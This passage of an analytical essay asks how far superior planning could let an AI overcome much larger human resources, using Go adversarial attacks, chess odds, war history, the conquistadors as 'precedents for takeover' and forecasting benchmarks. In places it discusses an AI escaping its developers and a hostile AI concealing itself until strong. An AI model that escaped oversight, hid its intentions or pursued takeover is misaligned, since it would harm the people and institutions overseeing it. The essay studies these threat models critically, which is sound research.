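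A research group led by Tony Wang trained a program solely to beat KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, it won more than 99 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97 percent when KataGo used some. Human amateurs could easily beat the program. Its best-known method was to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged whether the ring was safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the method in 2023 and used it to beat a top Go program in 14 out of 15 games.

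A program can be within a few points of perfect play in ordinary games and still lose almost every time to a strategy that ordinary games never produce. Wang's group found KataGo's weakness by training a program against KataGo itself, which they could run as often as they liked. The case supports Yudkowsky's premise that even very strong players can overlook a winning strategy. It gives less support to the idea that a planner can find one quickly, because generals do not have an exact copy of the enemy to practise against.

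Defences against the attack have had mixed success. KataGo's developers trained it on the positions it had misjudged, and Morse says the obvious versions of the attack no longer work. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, tested three ways to protect Go programs: training them on hand-built positions, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. These defences helped against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat each protected program in most games. Morse believes many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He says each would last only until developers trained KataGo on it, and that Shin exploited no weakness of this kind in his match.

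### StarCraft and the speed of carrying out a plan

Chess and Go test only the choice of move, because making the move takes no skill. In StarCraft II, players also have to give hundreds of orders in real time, and they can see only the parts of the map near their own units. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by 5–0.

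Part of that advantage had nothing to do with strategy. The program saw at once everything its units could see, while a person has to move the camera around the map, and in battles it gave orders faster and more precisely than people can. Komincz won a later game against a version that had to use the camera. DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Later in 2019 it reported that under these limits the program ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the game's European server. This put it among the strongest players but didn't show that it was far better than the best of them.

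DeepMind never published a series of games in which AlphaStar started later or with fewer workers than its opponent. Its later work, published in 2023, used recorded human games to test how well programs learn without playing. DeepMind's results therefore can't settle Hoel's guess that a 30-second delay would let top players win consistently. One reader of titotal's post notes that people regularly beat the built-in opponents in strategy games even when those opponents get extra resources. But those programs are weak players, so this is little evidence about contests between strong ones.

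### What real conflicts lack

The handicaps in these games are small compared with many real imbalances. Two stones in Go are worth about 11 percent more of the board, a rook about 15 percent more material and a queen 30 percent. An AI that had just escaped its developers would face armies and governments with thousands of times its resources. titotal suggests that with such an advantage, a less capable AI under human control might help beat a more capable one. But the chess results can't show how large an imbalance would decide a war, because nobody knows how to compare an advantage in soldiers or money with one in chess pieces.

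titotal mentions other differences that help the better planner: secret information, a larger choice of strategies, new technology, and the possibility that people on the stronger side will defect. Captured pieces also leave the board in chess, while an early success in a real conflict may bring money or allies, so a side that starts with little can become stronger as it wins.

Leela's success at odds relied on a good model of human mistakes, which its developers could build because people have recorded millions of chess games under the same rules. A commander can study an enemy's past campaigns, but there are few of them, and the weapons and leaders have usually changed since. Self-play can't replace these records because it needs exact rules, which war doesn't have.

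Chess players also know when the game has started, and the one who is ahead knows by how much. titotal expects people to have an overwhelming advantage if they discover a hostile AI early. One reader objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that detecting deception is a contest of intelligence. This objection weakens the comparison with titotal's games against Stockfish, where the amateur could see from the first move that the queen was missing and plan every exchange around it.

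## How much of the outcome of wars depends on the plan

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a formula that can express the value of a battle plan in soldiers. He supposed that every soldier aims at enemies he can see and hits them at a steady rate. Each side's losses then depend on how many people are shooting at it, so a larger army does more damage and also suffers less. If A soldiers fight B soldiers of equal quality, this quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

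A² − B² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, if 100 soldiers meet 140 all at once and nobody retreats, the 100 die and √(140² − 100²), or about 98, of the larger army survive. But if the 100 can catch the same enemy in two groups of 70, too far apart to help each other, they have √(100² − 70²), or about 71, soldiers left after beating the first group. Those 71 then beat the second group, and about 14 survive. The troops are the same in both cases, so the whole difference is strategic slack.

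Under the square law, an army of N soldiers beats M enemies who come in n equal groups if N² is greater than n × (M/n)², or equivalently if M is less than N√n. So 100 soldiers can beat up to 141 in two groups, 200 in four or 300 in nine. To beat ten times their number, they would have to catch the enemy in 100 groups. Making up for numbers with better soldiers is also hard. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that under the same law, an army facing twice its number needs to be four times as effective just to avoid losing.

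According to *Lanchester combat models*, Lanchester applied his square law to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar in 1805. Before the battle, Nelson had planned for 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. In a straight fight, the squares are 1,600 against 2,116, so he would lose. If 32 of his ships attack 23 of the enemy's while the other 8 hold off the remaining 23, the sums of the squares are 1,088 against 1,058, a narrow British advantage. Nelson won a far more lopsided victory with 27 ships against 33, but his crews also fired much faster, so the result is weak evidence for or against the formula.

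The square law is only an illustration, because it applies to one kind of fighting. When soldiers fight hand to hand along a narrow front, or fire artillery into an area without seeing their targets, Lanchester's linear law is supposed to apply instead. If the soldiers on both sides are equally effective, this law keeps A − B constant. The 100 would then have 30 left after fighting the first group of 70, and the second group would kill those 30 and have 40 survivors. The enemy would also have 40 survivors if all 140 fought together, so splitting them gains nothing. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that numbers also matter less under this law, so a few extra soldiers no longer make up for poor fighting skill.

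Battle data do little to show which law is right. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a reassessment of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law explained 99 percent of the variation in the data, but the linear law explained 90 percent and a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size, explained 94 percent. A battle that slowly wears an army down produces a smooth curve, which many formulas can match. The basic laws failed for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, and splitting the battle into phases or weighting forces differently did not help.

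*Lanchester combat models* suggests that the formula fits poorly because it describes "constant tactically-blind slaughter", in which nobody can keep good records, while the battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), random events also make simulations of particular battles diverge from what happened. The example shows that a plan can be worth 40 percent more soldiers, but a real enemy doesn't usually wait in two separate groups, and we can't tell from it how often a commander gets such a chance.

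### How armies use what they have

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to explain victory in land war with a broader idea, force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. According to a 2005 review, also titled *Military Power*, he gives force employment as large a role in deciding outcomes as the size of the armies and the sophistication of their technology.

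Biddle's account starts from the firepower of 1914, which killed anyone who crossed open ground in a crowd. Armies that adapted spread out, used cover, moved in small groups and suppressed the enemy with artillery as they advanced. Defenders placed their troops in depth and held reserves for a counterattack. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. In one of his cases, Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions and an enormous bombardment from the air. They lost several hundred tanks and gained about seven miles, because the German defence was deep enough to absorb the attack.

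He also found that since 1900 the side with the larger population, army or economy has won wars not much more than half the time. This doesn't prove that something other than resources decides wars, because the sample leaves out wars that never happened. A country that expects to lose usually gives way before the fighting starts, so the wars that do occur are mostly ones where the weaker side had some strength that these measures don't capture. That strength could be a better plan, but it could also be allies, distance or determination.

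Of about 795,000 coalition troops in the 1991 Gulf War, 240 were killed in combat, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle's 1996 essay "Victory Misunderstood" examines how much of the low losses was due to American equipment and how much to Iraqi incompetence. Part of his evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when American armoured cavalry met a Republican Guard force in a sandstorm and destroyed most of it almost without loss.

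Analysts had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer under changed conditions. The real Iraqi defenders had made serious mistakes, such as piling loose sand around their tanks, which stopped no shells and made the tanks easier to spot. Their outposts had also failed to warn them of the attack. When the simulated Iraqis avoided such mistakes, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their technology. Losses also rose when the Iraqis repeated their mistakes but the Americans lost their most advanced equipment, such as the sights that see heat through dust. Biddle concluded that Iraqi mistakes and American technology multiplied each other's effects, since mistakes do more harm against an enemy with new technology.

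The simulation is the closest thing war has to the odds games in chess, because it changes one side's play and keeps its material the same. But it is only a model, covers a single afternoon, and measures skill as much as planning. Soldiers need months or years of practice to dig in properly and pass on warnings, and better planning can't replace that practice. A planner could find large slack in an army's training but be unable to use it in a war that starts next week.

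According to the Dupuy Institute, an American group that studies past battles with statistics, Biddle thinks nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. He also calls the record of predictions based on force employment "poor".

### When the weaker side refuses a straight fight

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested the value of strategy using two centuries of wars from the Correlates of War, a standard data set. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments. He kept only the wars in which the stronger side still had at least five times the power of the weaker. For the United States and its allies against North Vietnam, he calculates a ratio of about 53 to one.

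He sorted strategies into two approaches. A direct approach attacks the enemy's ability to fight, as an invasion or a conventional defence does. An indirect approach attacks the enemy's will. The weak side does this through guerrilla war, and the strong side through what he called barbarism, the deliberate targeting of civilians. He hypothesized that the strong side wins when both use the same approach, because nothing offsets its extra power, and that the weak side wins when the approaches differ.

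The table combines his durations with case numbers from the later book version. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a review by Adrien Schu, reproduces those numbers.

| | Same approach | Opposite approach |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wars | 151 | 22 |
| Wars the weak side won | 35 (23 percent) | 14 (64 percent) |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

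If strategy caused the gap between 23 and 64 percent, its effect is very large. At a 64 percent win rate, the weak side would have won about 110 of the 173 wars instead of 49. That would be strategic slack on the scale that Yudkowsky's argument requires, and it would have come from a plan that people already knew.

Strategy probably explains only part of the gap. With only 22 wars in the right-hand column, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent. The weak side also didn't choose its strategy at random. Arreguín-Toft says that guerrillas need a refuge, such as mountains or a friendly border, and a population that will feed and hide them. A country with both has a better chance of winning whatever it does, and one with neither may have to defend itself conventionally. He grants that his statistics can support only a correlation, and that many civil and colonial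 wars left no record of the strategies or the forces.

His theory also explains little of the trend he set out to explain. The weak side won 12 percent of these wars in 1800–1849 and 51 percent in 1950–1999, a rise of 39 percentage points. Over roughly the same time, the share of opposite-approach wars rose from 6 to 22 percent. If the win rates in the table had held throughout, that shift would have added fewer than 7 points to the weak side's win rate. Schu similarly objects that the weak side's share of victories rose from 7 to 32 percent even in wars where both sides used the same approach, so there must be another cause.

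The Vietnam War shows how hard it is to credit a plan with the result. Arreguín-Toft concedes in the book that the communists had lost the military contest by 1969 and then delayed defeat, with horrible losses, until the United States gave up. Schu concludes that the two sides' will to continue decided the war. Even if outlasting the enemy was the plan, its success depended on North Vietnam's willingness to accept suffering, which a clever planner can't supply.

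Arreguín-Toft's theory fits the idea that strategies beat one another in a cycle. Guerrilla war beats a conventional invasion, and barbarism can beat guerrilla war. From 1830 to 1859 the Russian empire fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, who raided from mountain strongholds and vanished into the forests of Chechnya. The Russians finally cut down the forests, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the strongholds. Arreguín-Toft argues that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, but that armies can't switch freely because their weapons and training suit one kind of war. Guerrilla war also leaves the fighters' farms and families in the enemy's hands. Some of the weak sides that fought conventionally and lost may have known that guerrilla war was the better plan but decided that it put too much at risk.

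### Whether the same generals keep winning

Commanders who keep winning would suggest that most armies lack intelligent leadership, but some would keep winning by luck alone. In one story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that if the armies were evenly matched, about three in a hundred generals (one in 32) would do that by luck.

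In 2017 Ethan Arsht, an American blogger, used a method from baseball to try to separate generals' skill from luck. He collected 3,580 battles from Wikipedia, predicted each result from the number of troops on each side, and credited every general with the difference between his actual and predicted results. Napoleon ranked first, with almost 17 more victories than expected in 43 battles, and Julius Caesar was second with about 7. If Napoleon's battles had been coin tosses, his total would rarely have been more than 7 above or below the expected number, so luck is a poor explanation for his record.

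Napoleon's army could still explain his record. Arsht's model includes the number of soldiers but not their training or their officers, and Napoleon inherited the army of the French Revolution. But his enemies acted as though he himself mattered. In 1813 the coalition agreed to retreat when Napoleon led the opposing army and to attack when one of his marshals did. The coalition defeated him within a year, so even the general with the best record in the data could not overcome an opponent that had more resources and had adapted to him. Most other generals in the list fought so few battles that we can't tell from their scores whether they were skilled or lucky.

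### France in 1940

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is probably the best modern example of a plan that overturned the expected result, because the same army had two plans within a few months. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks against 4,200 Allied ones, and the Germans had half as many guns as the Allies. The first German plan, from October 1939, sent the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it and meant to put their best troops.

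Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of a German army group, argued for a different route. Most of the tanks would go through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French held lightly, then cross the river Meuse around Sedan and drive to the Channel behind the Allied armies in Belgium. His superiors resisted and moved him to another post. The idea reached Hitler in February 1940, and the army staff adopted a version of it. Seven of the ten armoured divisions went to the Ardennes sector. They began crossing the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting the Allied armies in two, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

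The new plan explains a great deal of this, since an attack through central Belgium would have met the Allies' strongest forces head on. But the plan also depended on French mistakes. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, had sent his best mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, north to the Netherlands, which left him little to close the gap at Sedan. The German columns in the Ardennes got stuck in a traffic jam that stretched back to the Rhine. Allied pilots saw some of it, but the Allied command did not react in time. Heavy bombing of those roads might have ended the campaign there. The German general staff knew it was gambling. Its chief, Franz Halder, said he would keep to the plan even if it had only a 10 percent chance, because only this plan could destroy the enemy.

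The plan was also one that people could imagine. In a map exercise in 1938, the French general André-Gaston Prételat concluded that German tanks could come through the Ardennes and reach the Meuse in about 60 hours. In 1940 they took about that long. The French high command had this estimate two years before the invasion and didn't act on it. France therefore had a good deal of slack of its own in May 1940. Gamelin could have kept the Seventh Army behind Sedan, and seeing this did not take a mind much better than his.

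In terms of the slack formula, most of Germany's gain came from exploiting a particular opponent. Manstein's plan was excellent against an enemy who would rush into Belgium and react slowly, but an enemy with a reserve in the right place might have trapped the best German divisions west of the Meuse.

### Cortés and Pizarro

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish conquests in America to argue that a small group can take over a much larger society without starting out anywhere near as powerful. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, was answering people who thought that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian and had not studied the cases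 in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took its ruler Moctezuma hostage. This was the boldest part of his plan, and it failed. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed more than half of them. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state long hostile to the Aztecs, and returned with allies.

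Cortés had a far larger army at the final siege than when he landed. According to Kokotajlo, in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so either army may have been the larger one. At least 98 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan was native, so it is misleading to say that a thousand men conquered an empire.

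Smallpox had also reached the city by then. It killed Moctezuma's successor after about 80 days in power, along with much of the army and its chain of command. It also killed some of Cortés's allies, but most of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. Kokotajlo's critics think that smallpox made the conquest possible. He answers that Afonso succeeded in Africa and Asia, where disease didn't help Europeans, and that his conclusion would hold even if Cortés and Pizarro had needed that help. The critics reply that Afonso took ports, not whole civilisations. Their argument is stronger, since holding a harbour with ships and cannon is much easier than ruling the country behind it.

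Francisco Pizarro's case is harder to explain away. In November 1532 he and 168 soldiers met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he came into the town square with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards attacked from hiding with horses, steel and guns, killed a great many of the attendants and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. The Inca state depended so heavily on its ruler that his army didn't attack while he was a prisoner. Disease played no direct part in the capture, although an earlier epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father and so helped start the civil war he had just won. Pizarro also found allies among the Incas' subjects and Atahualpa's defeated rivals.

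Atahualpa had no reason to expect the Spaniards to seize him, which makes Cajamarca an example of an option that the stronger side couldn't have anticipated. But Pizarro didn't invent the tactic on the spot. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that seizing the local ruler was ordinary Spanish practice, developed over decades in the Caribbean, and that the genius of Pizarro or Cortés doesn't explain the conquests. He gives more weight to native allies and disease.

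Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in a fight between Spaniards eight years earlier, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Any estimate of how a small force with better weapons and some cunning will fare has to include expeditions like that one.

The plan can still affect the outcome, mainly through diplomacy. Cortés saw that the Aztecs' enemies would fight for him, and after the victory the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. A planner who starts with little can gain a great deal this way, provided the stronger side already has enemies willing to do most of the fighting.

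### The raid on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack Russian bomber bases thousands of kilometres from the front. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) describes how more than 100 drones flew out of containers on trucks and struck four airfields, including one in Siberia and one in the Arctic. The SBU had spent about a year and a half preparing.

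The 117 drones that the SBU counts in *Anniversary of the "Spider’s Web" special operation* cost less than $1,000 each, or under $117,000 in total, not counting the trucks, the warehouse and the agents. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft hit and $7 billion in damage, while TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026) gives Russia's figure as $26 million. Independent counts fall between the two. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the probable losses at 11 bombers and a cargo plane, and The Insider estimates that 12 to 14 bombers went out of service, at least temporarily. This is about a fifth of the combat-ready aircraft of the two types that the drones hit. Russia can't easily replace them, because nobody has built either type since the early 1990s.

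Luck affected how much the plan achieved. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that a fifth strike, on the Ukrainka base in the far east, failed when the munitions exploded on the way. According to Novini.LIVE, which cites the Wall Street Journal, one of the Russian truck drivers, who didn't know what he was carrying, accidentally shifted the roof of his cargo and saw the drones. The organisers told him they were for watching animals at hunting lodges, and he drove on, but a more suspicious driver could have ended eighteen months of work.

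The raid did not weaken Russia's air attacks on Ukraine. The Insider counts an average of about 90 missiles and drones a day in January 2025 and 140 a day in August, and the heaviest attacks through August all came after the raid. One reason is that 95 to 97 percent of the weapons were drones, which don't need bombers. The surviving bombers also flew more often. The plan was brilliant, but the number of bombers wasn't what limited the attacks.

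The raid did make the bombers more expensive to use. To prevent another one, Russia moved most of them to the Far East, mainly to Ukrainka, the target of the failed fifth strike. A mission that had taken 4 or 5 hours of flying now takes about 23. The Insider estimates that the cost of one mission rose from at most $100,000 to nearly $500,000. The engines of one type of bomber reportedly have a limit of 200 hours a year, which 9 such missions would use up. These costs may add up over years, but the raid, which took a year and a half to plan in secret, had not changed the course of the war after three months.

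### What hindsight adds

All these cases come from people who already knew the outcome. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (*International Security*, 2000), Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, asks whether anyone can really plan a war. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and answers ten arguments that it doesn't work. One of them is that people can't tell beforehand which risks are reasonable, so they judge a gamble wise or foolish by whether it led to victory.

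Judging a plan by its outcome can mislead. Suppose half of all plans are good and win 60 percent of the time, while the other half are poor and win 30 percent of the time. A victory raises the chance that the plan was good only from 50 percent to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.15), or about 67 percent. Outcomes mislead even more when plans are unlikely to work. If ten generals each try a plan with a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of them succeeds about 65 percent of the time, and later officers study the one who succeeded. Halder would have been among those who failed if the bombers had found his columns in the Ardennes.

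Betts thinks sensible strategy is difficult and risky but not an illusion. What worked in one war, he argues, may fail in another that looks similar, and he rates the prospects of successfully carrying out any particular strategy as "weak at best". Much of his scepticism concerns the steps between the plan and the result, where orders go astray, allies disagree and the enemy does something unexpected. A planner far more intelligent than Halder would choose better gambles, but armies of ordinary people would still have to carry them out.

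## How close people already are to the limit in forecasting and persuasion

A planner needs to judge the odds better to choose a better gamble than Halder's, and needs to be persuasive to get other people to carry it out. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, a superhuman planner would have little advantage over trained people in either skill. Researchers have since tested AI systems against some of the best human forecasters and persuaders. These contests can show who is ahead, but not how much better than both sides it is possible to be. In forecasting, the room for improvement depends partly on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

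### Why a much better forecaster sees only a little further

When errors grow exponentially, even a huge gain in measurement accuracy extends the predictability horizon only slightly. Suppose a forecaster measures an object's position to within a metre, and her error doubles every day. An instrument that measures to within a millimetre is a thousand times more precise, but it lets her forecast only about ten days further ahead.

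Mathematicians call a system chaotic when small errors grow exponentially like this. Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, calculates that in pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round disks. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Nobody can launch a ball more precisely than that, so even a perfect player couldn't plan much beyond the twelfth bounce.

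Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that a superintelligence could not outperform people. Others, such as forecasting a chaotic system far ahead, are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Such a forecast always starts with some error, because instruments have limited precision, theories are approximations, and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

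Weather forecasting may have little room left for improvement. Heninger and Johnson say that the best simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay on GreaterWrong, puts the limit for any forecaster at two weeks. If both figures are right, a perfect forecaster could predict the weather only about four days further ahead than existing models.

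Some things about chaotic systems can still be predicted. Nobody can say where a pinball will be after thirty bounces, but someone who has watched thousands of games can say how often it ends up in each part of the table. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of statistical prediction. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so these predictions fail too.

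### Chaos in war

In his unfinished book *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz seems to offer a theory of war while denying that war allows simplification, generalisation or prediction. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, tries to explain this by arguing that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear, meaning that effects aren't proportional to their causes. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum that swings over three magnets is chaotic, because a tiny change in where you release it can change which magnet it ends up at.

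Beyerchen also uses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's distinction between three kinds of chance: pure randomness, tiny causes that grow into large effects, and "analytical blindness", our failure to see how things are connected. A more intelligent planner could see some of the connections that people miss but could do little about randomness or tiny causes. Clausewitz's examples, such as fog that keeps a report from reaching the commander, are mostly accidents that no planner could foresee.

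Beyerchen was interpreting a book, so his argument can't show how chaotic real wars are. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a study for RAND, looked for chaos in a simple computer model of a battle in which each side decides whether to send in reinforcements according to the state of the fighting. Adding troops to one side sometimes gave that side a worse result. The study linked this to mathematical chaos in the model and showed that larger, more complex models can have the same problem.

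An invented battle shows how extra troops can hurt. Red starts with 1,000 soldiers, and every hour each side loses a tenth as many soldiers as the other side has. Blue's commander counts his troops every hour and sends for 500 reserves once he has 700 or fewer. The reserves take three hours to arrive, and Blue retreats if it has fewer than 400 soldiers before then.

| Blue's soldiers at the start | Blue sends for reserves after | Blue's strength three hours later | Result for Blue |
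|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 hour | 391 | Retreats |
| 800 | 1 hour | 444 | Reserves arrive and Blue wins |
| 820 | 2 hours | 392 | Retreats |
| 850 | 2 hours | 425 | Reserves arrive and Blue wins |

With 820 soldiers instead of 800, Blue still has 720 after the first hour, so the commander waits another hour before asking for help. He loses more from that delay than he gains from the 20 extra soldiers.

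Many military modellers admit that their models can't predict who will win, but trust them to show which of two forces is better. The journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) points out that even this use works only if adding combat power never makes the outcome worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, warns that adding chance doesn't automatically fix a model that fails this condition, because the results can depend heavily on where the modeller adds randomness and how much. A planner that searched for strategies by simulating wars might therefore choose a plan that looked good only because of a quirk in the model.

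The evidence is weaker for real battles. The irregular results in the invented battle come from a rigid rule about when to call for help, and a competent commander would break that rule once he saw the reserves would arrive too late.

### Steering instead of predicting

Blue's commander can win without a better forecast by sending for the reserves at the start. They arrive after three hours, and he wins with any of the four starting forces. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* likewise expects a capable AI to make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

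A planner can also correct course. Suppose the forecaster with the one-metre instrument wants to keep the object on a fixed path. Every morning she measures how far it has strayed and pushes it back to within a metre of the path. By the next morning that error has doubled to at most two metres, and she pushes again, so the object is never more than two metres off, even after a year. With the millimetre instrument, it is never more than two millimetres off.

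A thousandfold gain in precision gives a forecaster only ten more days, but it lets a planner who can correct her course stay a thousand times closer to her intended path for as long as she keeps correcting it. Barak and Edelman's claim that skill helps less the further ahead one plans holds for long forecasts, but it doesn't follow that skill helps little in long campaigns.

Steering requires resources. If the error doubles every night and the planner can push the object back by at most ten metres a day, she can't recover from a storm that blows it eleven metres off the path. The error grows to 22 metres overnight, and she can only reduce it to 12. The next day she can only reduce it to 14, and it keeps growing. Similarly, a commander without reserves may see clearly what is going wrong but be unable to correct it.

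Plans that work across many outcomes also have a drawback, since they do worse than a plan made for the outcome that occurs. Suppose a war could take any of ten equally likely courses. A plan made for one course wins 90 percent of the time on that course and 5 percent on any other, while a cautious plan wins 60 percent of the time whatever happens. Without a forecast, the specialised plan wins only 13.5 percent of the time on average, so the cautious plan is far better. Perfect foresight would raise the chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent by showing which specialised plan to use. Chaos prevents any planner from gaining those last 30 points, but one who can find the cautious plan still does much better than one who can't.

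Heninger and Johnson write that intelligence becomes "much less useful" without better predictions, though not useless. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but argues that a superintelligence could still outsmart humanity. Neither essay measures how chaotic politics or war is.

### How AI compares with the best forecasters

*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues on forecasting political and economic events. The study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit, though the best ones may not have been.

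Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test on which superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best AI model 0.122. By October 2025, on a revised scale that adjusts for question difficulty, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

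In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Half of the test's questions are about data series, such as share prices, interest rates and counts of armed conflict, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first with a named maker to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

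"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one measured would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was around 15 percent. Those gaps may be real, but the data are too noisy to show it.

The comparison also uses old human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. The institute says its statistical adjustment for the two-year gap becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

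Good Judgment also asks whether the models do any forecasting of their own. Everyone who answers a market question sees the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who copied that price every time would score 70.9 on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6.

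The benchmark's simple AI models score 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all their apparent skill comes from the market. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better once he corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

His figures also give a rough way to convert forecasting skill into days of news, much as chess odds convert skill into pieces. Ten days of news improved the market's Brier score by about 0.0076, from 0.0843 ten days before the forecast was due to 0.0767 on the due date. Superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220, so their skill would be equivalent to about 23 and 29 days of news. The statistical uncertainty runs from a few days to about seven weeks, and the superforecasters answered only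 57 of these questions. Still, the advantage over a free public price is modest.

### Newer contests with people

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of its professional forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions that both answer in the same season. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions put to the bots, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

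The table combines results from *AI forecasting in 2026*, which summarizes eleven Metaculus analyses, and from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18 percent lower than the Pros did.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros, per question | Larger than chance would explain? |
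|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots almost caught up within about a year. Judging by the p-value Wilson reports, the summer result has a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be slightly ahead. But the Pros no longer have a lead like the one they had in early 2025. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The Pros may have had help from AI, since *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters use language models. If so, people with AI tools only matched AI working alone.

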